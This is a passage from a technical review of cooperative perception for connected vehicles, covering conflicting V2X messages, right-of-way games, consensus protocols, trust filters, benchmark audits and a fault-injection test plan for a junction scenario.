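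A vehicle's plan can conflict with how it moves. If the plan includes speed limits, this is easy to check by comparing them with the speed in each new awareness message. If a car's plan gives a range of 13 to 14 m/s and the car then reports 11 m/s, the ego vehicle should discard that range and return to the wider prediction. If the reported speed is outside the range by no more than the measurement error, the ego vehicle can wait for another message.

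Some announcements conflict from the start, as when a car's turn signal and its predicted path disagree. The ego vehicle should then leave room for both the signaled and the predicted path, which the Ohio State planner cannot do because it predicts only one path for each vehicle. An announcement that would let the ego vehicle go first needs more evidence than one that would make it wait, because wrongly going first has worse consequences than wrongly waiting.

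### Who gives way

In *Deception for Advantage in Connected and Automated Vehicle Decision-Making Games*, Li, Huang and colleagues model two cars approaching a junction without traffic lights. Each can pass or yield. If both pass, each receives a large penalty for the risk of a collision. If one passes, the other loses the time it takes the first to clear the junction. If both yield, both lose time and have to decide again.

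With perfect knowledge, the car that decides first passes and the other yields. Uncertainty changes this. Let p be the probability, in the view of the car that decides first, that the other has already decided to pass. The simple order is the only stable outcome as long as

p < (L + l + |dA − dB|) / (v × R),

where L is the width of the road, l the length of a car, dA and dB the cars' distances from the junction, and v their speed. With a 7 m road, 4.5 m cars, a difference of 2 m and 50 km/h, the time at stake is about one second. If a collision counts as much as 100 seconds of delay, a doubt of 1% is enough to allow another outcome, in which the leading car yields. Li and colleagues expect this cautious outcome to dominate as perception gets worse.

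Dishonest cars can exploit that caution by sharing false information to win the right of way. In simulations, such deception made traffic at the junction worse than when cars relied entirely on their own perception. The ego vehicle should therefore not base its decision on a claim that benefits the sender if it can check the claim against its own sensors or reports from others.

Manoeuvre coordination messages can replace this guessing with an explicit agreement, but a lost message could leave the two cars with different information about whether they have agreed. A safe rule is for the car that accepts a request to start giving way at once, and for the car that made the request to go first only after receiving the acceptance.

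If 80% of messages arrive, the first attempt succeeds 64% of the time, because both the request and the reply must arrive. In 16% of cases the request arrives but the reply is lost, so both cars wait because the ego vehicle does not know that the other is waiting. In the other 20% the request is lost and the normal rules of the road still apply. Each attempt takes two message periods, or 200 milliseconds, so seven fit into the 1.5 seconds available. The chance that at least one succeeds is over 99.9% if losses are independent.

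Prescriptive messages avoid the negotiation, but they make every car depend on one station's view. If R tells the ego vehicle to go while a van blocks R's view of the side road, the instruction sets the order of the connected cars but does not account for any car hidden behind the van. The ego vehicle should treat such an instruction as permission to go and still check that the road is clear.

### Keeping every vehicle on the same version

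When more than two cars are involved, one may act on an agreement that the others have since replaced. Consensus protocols, which computer networks use to keep copies of data identical, are meant to prevent this.

In *Wireless Intelligent Distributed Consensus System for Autonomous Driving*, Li (2025) adapted the Raft protocol. One station acts as leader and sends a proposed order of passage to the others. Each checks the proposal and replies, and the order takes effect when more than half have agreed. Two conflicting orders cannot both take effect, because any two majorities share at least one member. Stations that missed the vote learn the result from the leader's regular messages.

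Li tested this with model cars, about the size of a toy, at a blind junction. Without the protocol, two cars that drove towards the junction at random speeds and from random distances collided in 21.5% of 400 runs. With it, each group size had 200 runs:

| Stations, including a roadside unit | Time to agree, if a car makes the proposal | Runs with a collision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 929 ms | 5.5% |
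| 4 | 1,146 ms | 5.0% |
| 5 | 1,149 ms | 3.5% |
| 6 | 1,370 ms | 3.0% |
| 7 | 1,374 ms | 1.0% |

The comparison overstates the protocol's benefit, because the cars without it made no attempt to avoid each other. The delays are a more serious problem for the ego vehicle at the junction. Agreement between three stations would take 0.9 of its 1.5 seconds, and agreement between seven would take about 1.4. The delay was about 250 milliseconds shorter when the leader made the proposal itself. Li used a long-range, low-power radio that sends 2.4 KB a second, while ITS-G5 transmits at least 3 megabits a second, so a car's own radio should be much faster. Stations in larger groups also interfere with each other's signals, and in Li's simulations agreement became less reliable with more than 15 stations.

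Raft can handle stations that stop responding, but not ones that send false data. *Wireless Distributed Consensus in Vehicle to Vehicle Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) starts from practical Byzantine fault tolerance (PBFT), which needs at least 3f + 1 stations to tolerate f faulty or dishonest ones. The ego vehicle, A, B and R make four stations, so they can tolerate one such station.

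PBFT has three phases. The leader announces the proposal, the stations confirm to each other that they have received the same one, and they then confirm that enough others have done so. Feng and colleagues added three things:

- **Vetoes.** Before the vote, any vehicle can object to a plan that it cannot carry out safely. In ordinary PBFT a vehicle can only abstain, so the majority could overrule the only car that sees a pedestrian.
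- **Plan trees.** A proposal can contain several alternative plans. Vehicles strike out the ones they object to, and a fixed rule, such as the shortest duration, picks one of the rest.
- **Gossip.** Vehicles that know the result pass it on to those that missed it.

In a simulation of ten vehicles where each transmission had a 90% chance of arriving, all ten learned the result in 88.5% of rounds with gossip and 16.6% without it. Even with gossip, at least one vehicle did not learn the result in 11.5% of rounds.

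Feng and colleagues also simulated seven vehicles that each made a wrong observation with a given probability. At 25%, a vehicle took the right action 75.4% of the time with their protocol, 75.0% when cars simply passed the leader's decision down the line, and 58.6% when one central car decided. At 40%, a vehicle took a wrong action 9.5% of the time with their protocol and 19.7% with the central car. Vehicles that took neither a right nor a wrong action did nothing. The protocol's main advantage at high error rates is that vehicles sometimes do nothing instead of taking a wrong action. This helps only if they have a safe default, which for the ego vehicle at the junction has to be slowing down.

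The extra safeguards take time because each round needs a request for objections, the replies, PBFT's three phases, and at least one gossip step. If each step takes one 100-millisecond message period, a round lasts at least 0.6 seconds even when no messages are lost. The leader also waits for a reply from every other vehicle. With four vehicles and an 80% chance of delivering each message, there is only a 26% chance that all three requests and all three replies arrive on the first attempt.

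Vehicles can also use consensus to agree on what they see. *CONClave* (2024) combines authenticated consensus with trust scores. In tests with 1,100 injected faults and attacks, where a motion-capture system recorded the true positions, it detected 96.7% of misaligned sensors, 83.5% of software faults and 67.3% of objects that attackers had invented or removed. *TruPercept*, the visibility-weighted method described earlier, detected about 30% to 34% of each. *CONClave* also detected faults 1.83 times as fast on average. It still missed about a third of the invented and removed objects, the kind of false data at issue between A, B and R.

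An agreement binds only the vehicles that took part in it. If the hidden car on the side road has no radio, it may pull out even if the ego vehicle, A, B and R all agree that the ego vehicle goes first. The ego vehicle should therefore start slowing down while the others are still voting, and cancel the braking only when independent evidence shows that the side road is clear or that the car on it is waiting.

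## Testing whether a system copes

Testers can learn little about the cause of a collision from the collision alone. The sender may have left the other car out of its message, the radio may have lost the message, or the ego vehicle may have matched the report to the wrong object. Testers therefore need to measure every step from the sender to the driving decision.

### What to measure at each step

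| Step | Measure | What a bad value points to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sending | Share of time the channel is busy; reports received per object | Busy channel, many reports per object: weak duplicate filters. Quiet channel, one report per object: nothing left to cross-check |
| Receiving | Share of messages that arrive; age of the newest data | Radio collisions, distance or blocked signals |
| Matching | Share of real objects known; ghost rate | Few objects known: blocked views or noisy sensors. Many ghosts: position errors or too narrow a gate |
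| Merging | Squared error divided by stated variance | Well above 1: double counting or a constant error. Well below 1: too much caution |
| Contradictions | Detection rate; false alarms per hour; time to alarm | Missed lies, honest senders excluded, or alarms that come too late |
| Driving | Collisions; unnecessary braking; time lost | Ignored warnings, or braking for ghosts |

Several of these measures only make sense in pairs. In the highway simulation by Mohammadisarab and colleagues, an average of 2.8 of the 3.4 reports about each object arrived, so there were still reports to compare despite lost messages. The share of known objects should be read with the ghost rate, because larger satellite errors barely changed the share but clearly raised the ghost rate. Distance also matters, so *Evaluating Redundancy Mitigation in Vulnerable Road User Awareness Messages for Bicycles* (2025) counts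 only the vulnerable road users within 50 m of the ego vehicle, where interactions are much more likely.

False alarms are easier to judge per hour than per report. If the ego vehicle meets 200 senders an hour and wrongly flags 1% of them, it distrusts two honest senders every hour. The time taken to raise an alarm also needs a limit. At the junction, the ego vehicle has only 1.5 seconds in which it can still choose to stop gently, so an alarm that takes three seconds comes too late.

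Testers should also run the ego vehicle on its own sensors alone in the same scenes. *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this comparison to separate errors that cooperation causes from errors that it fails to correct. In either group, the system can miss, misplace or invent an object, which gives six types of error. With position errors added, the odds of a driving violation rose by 16.9% for each extra object that the ego vehicle located correctly on its own but misplaced when cooperating.

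They also measured collisions in the driving simulator CARLA, always with a roadside unit near the ego vehicle. The delays were 0.5 to 1 second, and the position errors were up to 0.6 m and 0.6 degrees:

| What the roadside unit shares | Routes with a collision, no faults | With delay | With position error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 36.8% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| Object lists | 26.3% | 36.8% | 31.6% |
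| Raw data | 26.3% | 31.6% | 42.1% |
| Features (F-Cooper) | 31.6% | 31.6% | 42.1% |
| Features (V2X-ViT) | 26.3% | 42.1% | 26.3% |

With object lists, the delay removed the whole benefit, and some of the other systems did worse than a car driving alone. But every percentage is a multiple of one nineteenth, which implies 19 routes. So 26.3% and 36.8% would be five and seven routes, a difference too small to rank the systems. The study does show that a cooperative system can lose its advantage under ordinary faults.

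### Why average accuracy can hide a dangerous conflict

If the ego vehicle detects 99 of the 100 cars around it, its detection rate is 99% whether the missed car is parked 150 m behind it or about to pull out of a side road. Average precision is also nearly the same in both cases.

Overlap also doesn't show the direction of a position error. A box 1 m too close to the ego vehicle overlaps the true box as much as one 1 m too far away, but only the second makes the ego vehicle brake too late. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared scores for single-vehicle detectors with the collision rate in simulated driving. Mean average precision had an absolute correlation of 0.70 with the collision rate. The paper's own score, which also checks whether the predicted box covers the side of the object facing the ego vehicle, had an absolute correlation of 0.93.

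They then tested cooperative detection on TUMTraf-V2X, a set of recordings from a vehicle and roadside sensors at a junction near Munich. With lidar only, cooperation raised the ordinary score from 57.0 to 67.5. Under a score that gives more weight to the near side of each object, the gain shrank from 10.5 points to 0.7, because the cooperative system tended to place objects slightly too far from the ego vehicle, an error that the ordinary score largely hides. With lidar and cameras together, the gain shrank less, from 9.2 points to 7.5.

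Antonopoulos and colleagues make a related point about their occupancy grid, where one uncertain cell next to a vehicle can matter more than many distant ones. In *An Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Perception for Occlusion Risk Mitigation*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) propose a measure that does not average out such a danger. Each hidden road user has a risk weight, capped at 1, that grows with relative speed and falls with the square of the distance. The measure adds up this weight for as long as the road user stays hidden, and a vehicle's score is the total for its worst hidden road user. A score of 100 milliseconds is equivalent to that long at maximum risk, and the team call anything over 200 milliseconds high.

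This suits blocked views better than contradictions. The risk drops to zero as soon as one road user can observe the other, so a ghost or a disputed car would not count toward it. For contradictions, a tester can instead report the measures in the first table separately for objects that could reach the ego vehicle's path before the vehicle can stop, and give the worst cases along with the average.

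Accuracy scores also cannot replace a count of collisions. Liao and colleagues estimate that cooperation could cut collisions at an intersection from 5.48 to 2.67 a year, but they derive this by applying an assumed correlation of −0.8 to a 7.5-point gain in accuracy, and they acknowledge that their assumptions are strong.

### An audit of three benchmarks

*How Evaluation Choices Change the Measured Benefit of Cooperative Perception* (Zhao, Tang and Zhang, October 2026) examines how far benchmark results can be trusted. The study used one family of lidar-based networks that share features, and three benchmarks. V2X-Sim is simulated, DAIR-V2X contains real recordings from one vehicle and one roadside unit at a time, and V2X-Real has several of each.

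On V2X-Sim they removed or corrupted partners, meaning the other vehicles and the roadside unit, and measured average precision at 50% overlap:

| Configuration | Score | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All partners | 94.8 | |
| Without the roadside unit | 94.7 | −0.1 |
| Ego vehicle alone | 88.4 | −6.4 |
| One corrupted partner, left in | 94.1 | −0.7 |
| The corrupted partner removed | 93.9 | −0.9 |
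| Trust filter that checks partners against the roadside unit | 81.5 | −13.3 |
| Trust filter that checks partners against the ego vehicle | 73.7 | −21.1 |

One test corrupted a partner by adding random noise to its features, three times as strong as their normal variation. This lowered the score by only 0.7 points because the other partners saw the same objects. Even a perfect defence, which always removed the right partner, did not improve the score.

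The trust filters did far more damage than the corruption. Zhao, Tang and Zhang explain that, with no threat present, the filters mostly suppressed useful information from honest partners. The scores behind the filters were also not very accurate. The better one ranked an honest partner above a corrupted one about 79% of the time, and the other about 69%. Another reason may be that a partner is most useful when it sees something the reference does not, which a filter can easily mistake for an inconsistency. This would fit the larger loss when the reference was the ego vehicle, though the study did not test this explanation.

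Lost information cannot be the whole explanation, because both filters scored below the 88.4 that the ego vehicle reached without partners. One possibility, which the paper leaves open, is that the filters altered the shared features in a way that the network's training did not cover.

Suppose an attack wipes out every detection, while the filter keeps the score at 81.5 whether or not the attack is present. By a rough calculation, the filter would improve the average score only if the attack were present in more than 14% of frames. Trust filters can still be useful, since preventing one collision may be worth many points of accuracy. But because a filter can lower accuracy when there is no attack, the first test of any trust filter should contain only honest senders.

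On real data, cooperation helped, but the size of the benefit depended partly on how the team measured it. On DAIR-V2X, the roadside unit raised the score for cars from 68.5 to 75.6. On V2X-Real, the team merged all object classes into one, looked only 76.8 m ahead and behind, and measured a gain of 1.6 points. Under the official rules, with three classes and 100 m, the published gain is 14.6 points. The two gains come from differently trained networks, so the rules do not explain the whole difference. But merging the classes gives less weight to pedestrians and trucks, for which the team think a second viewpoint helps most.

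They also asked whether a roadside unit helps more when no other connected vehicle is nearby. On one part of V2X-Real, it added 3.4 points in such frames and 0.2 points in the others, a ratio of about 17. However, the frames without other connected vehicles also had more distant objects and came from different scenes. The factor of 17 did not hold up on a broader part of the data, where the ratio fell to 3.3, or within a single scene that had both kinds of frame, where it was 1.7. With gains measured as percentages, the ratio was instead higher within the single scene (2.1) than on the broader data (1.7). They conclude that the ratio on the broader data does not exceed four under any reading, but their table lists 7.6 for the fully trained network when gains are in points.

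The number of partners also varied widely. In one part of V2X-Real, 27% of frames had no partner within 70 m, while in another only 7 of 1,253 frames had none. A buyer can learn little about early deployment from an average over the second part, because most early journeys will have few partners or none.

The team recommend five practices:

- Follow each benchmark's official rules and give the score for every class.
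- Include tests with the ego vehicle alone and without roadside units.
- Group results by the number of partners, name the data used, and compare frames from similar scenes.
- Treat robustness results from dense, error-free simulations as upper bounds.
- Retrain older methods for comparison and state how much results vary between runs. Two runs of the same network differed by 1.3 points, more than the gap between some competing methods.

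The finding about corruption applies only narrowly. The noise was random, and the team did not test an attack optimised against the detector, though they say one might change the result. The gradual attacks on CAD, for instance, moved a single car by altering a tiny part of the shared data. The simulated roadside unit knew its exact position, and the study left out delay, lost messages and limited bandwidth. The vehicles shared features, so the scores do not carry over directly to object lists. An ego vehicle that receives only lists has no trained network that might learn to discount noise.

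### What simulated and real datasets contain

The main datasets differ in which faults they contain:

| Dataset | Who shares data | Timing errors | Position errors | Equipment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPV2V, V2XSet, V2X-Sim (simulated) | Several vehicles, with roadside units in the last two | Only what testers add | Only what testers add | Testers can choose |
| V2V4Real | Two vehicles | 30 to 50 ms | Satellite and motion-sensor errors | Same sensors on both |
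| DAIR-V2X, V2X-Seq | One vehicle, one roadside unit | 30 to 50 ms | Visible shifts between lidar and camera | Vehicle and roadside sensors |
| V2X-Real | Several vehicles and roadside units | Lidars synchronised, cameras not | Real positioning errors | Vehicle and roadside sensors |
| TUMTraf-V2X | One vehicle, one roadside unit | Clocks synchronised over a network | About 0.2 m after correction | Similar lidars and cameras |
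| CooperScene | Three vehicles, one roadside unit | Clocks synchronised by satellite | About 0.2 m after correction | Roadside unit has no camera |

Most of the figures on real datasets come from *CooperScene* (Wu, Mo and colleagues, 2026). The details on cameras in V2X-Real come from *CATS-V2V* (2025), which describes a different dataset and is unrelated to the CATS trust system. A timing error of 50 milliseconds shifts the recorded position of a car travelling at 50 km/h by 0.7 m, so the older real recordings contain unintended contradictions. Almost none of these datasets record the lost messages that leave an ego vehicle with data one or two seconds old.

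CooperScene is the exception because it includes measurements from real C-V2X radios alongside the sensor data. With three partners and an unlimited network, V2VNet scored 0.75. Over the measured radio link it scored 0.23, about the same as a single vehicle, because its 30 MB of features took over 100 seconds to send. CoSDH, which sends much less, fell from 0.73 to 0.61. Object lists are far smaller, but they would still be affected by the packet loss and changing delays in these measurements.

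Data from mixed equipment is harder to find. *HeCoFuse* (2025) studied vehicles with different sensors by switching off individual lidars and cameras in TUMTraf-V2X, a dataset chosen because its two stations have similar sensors. This imitates missing sensors, but not two manufacturers whose detectors report different confidence for the same car.

The recordings contain real disagreements between stations in the sensor data, but not in the labels. For CooperScene, software detected objects in each station's data, averaged the overlapping boxes and discarded the less confident ones. People then corrected what remained, so each car has a single label. To study contradictions, a tester has to run a detector separately on each station's data and compare the lists of detected objects. The reference also has an alignment error of 0.2 m, so a tester cannot use the recordings to confirm a stated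 accuracy much finer than that.

No dataset in the table contains deliberately false reports, so testers have to add them. Real recordings are best for checking ghosts and stated uncertainty, but the last step, checking for collisions, requires simulation because the other cars in a recording cannot react if the ego vehicle brakes.

### A short test plan

The test plan uses the junction, with the ego vehicle 60 m away and travelling at 50 km/h. Before testing starts, the equipment should pass ETSI's interoperability tests, since a misread accuracy field would distort every later result. Each test runs in two versions, one with a car approaching on the side road and one with the road empty. The empty-road version is needed because a system that always stops would otherwise pass every test.

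The first round injects one fault at a time:

| Fault | How to inject it | What a sound system does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duplicates | Deliver A's report ten times, first as exact copies, then through other stations under new identifiers | Keeps one car with a standard deviation of about 1 m. A value of 0.32 m means it counted every copy |
| Delay | Hold A's reports back by 0.1, 0.4, 1 and 2 s, first with true time stamps, then with a clock error that makes them look new | Widens its uncertainty as the data age. With the false clock, detects that A's moving cars lag while its parked cars do not |
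| Bias | Shift all of A's objects by 0.5, 1 and 2 m, then only the car on the side road | Estimates and removes the common shift. Treats the shift of a single car as a contradiction |
| False reports | Let A invent a car, then let R report an occupied road as free, then let two senders tell the same lie | Slows early and gently while the conflict lasts, and does not exclude the honest senders |

Delay tests can easily be too weak to make any data expire. *LAST-V2X* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple check. If a sender transmits every T seconds with a normal delay of L, losing k messages in a row makes the data at least kT + L old. Suppose the ego vehicle ignores data more than one second old and L is 0.05 seconds. At ten messages a second, ten in a row must be lost to guarantee that the data expire. If A reports the car only every 0.9 seconds, as ETSI's default rules allow at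 5 m/s, two are enough.

The same work separates data that are visibly old from data that look new but are wrong. A receiver can detect old data from the time stamp and respond cautiously, so the second kind deserves more test runs. The system can also fail without any fault, because a hidden car without a radio may go unreported. The test plan should include that case too.

In the second round, the tester combines the faults. Four faults that can each be on or off give 16 combinations, 11 of which contain more than one fault. Some of these are worse than the same faults separately. If B repeats A's biased report, for example, the ego vehicle receives two matching reports of a wrong position, and a majority vote would favour them over one honest sender's report. Mohammadisarab and colleagues added sensor noise, lost messages and satellite errors one after another, which shows the effect of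 adding each fault to the earlier ones but not every interaction between them.

Every run with faults needs a matched run in which the ego vehicle receives the true data and everything else stays the same. LAST-V2X counts a failure as caused by communication only if the faulty run is unsafe and the matched run is safe. It then searches for the smallest set of faults that still causes the failure. It tests warnings based on awareness messages and traffic-light data, but the method also applies to object lists. A third run, using only the ego vehicle's own sensors, shows whether cooperation did better than no cooperation.

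A tester should decide in advance what counts as a pass. With a car on the side road, a pass could mean no collisions that the matched run avoids. With an empty road, it could mean losing no more than about half a second, roughly the delay from easing off at the junction and speeding up again. If 300 runs produce no collision, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate for runs like these is below about 1%. Running each of the 16 combinations 300 times in both versions of the junction takes 9,600 simulated runs with faults, plus the matched runs.

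Tests with a fixed set of faults won't show how a system copes with an attacker who adapts. In the last round, testers should therefore search for the smallest false shift in the data, or the best-timed false message, that causes a collision or a hard stop. They should repeat the search after every change to the trust filter.
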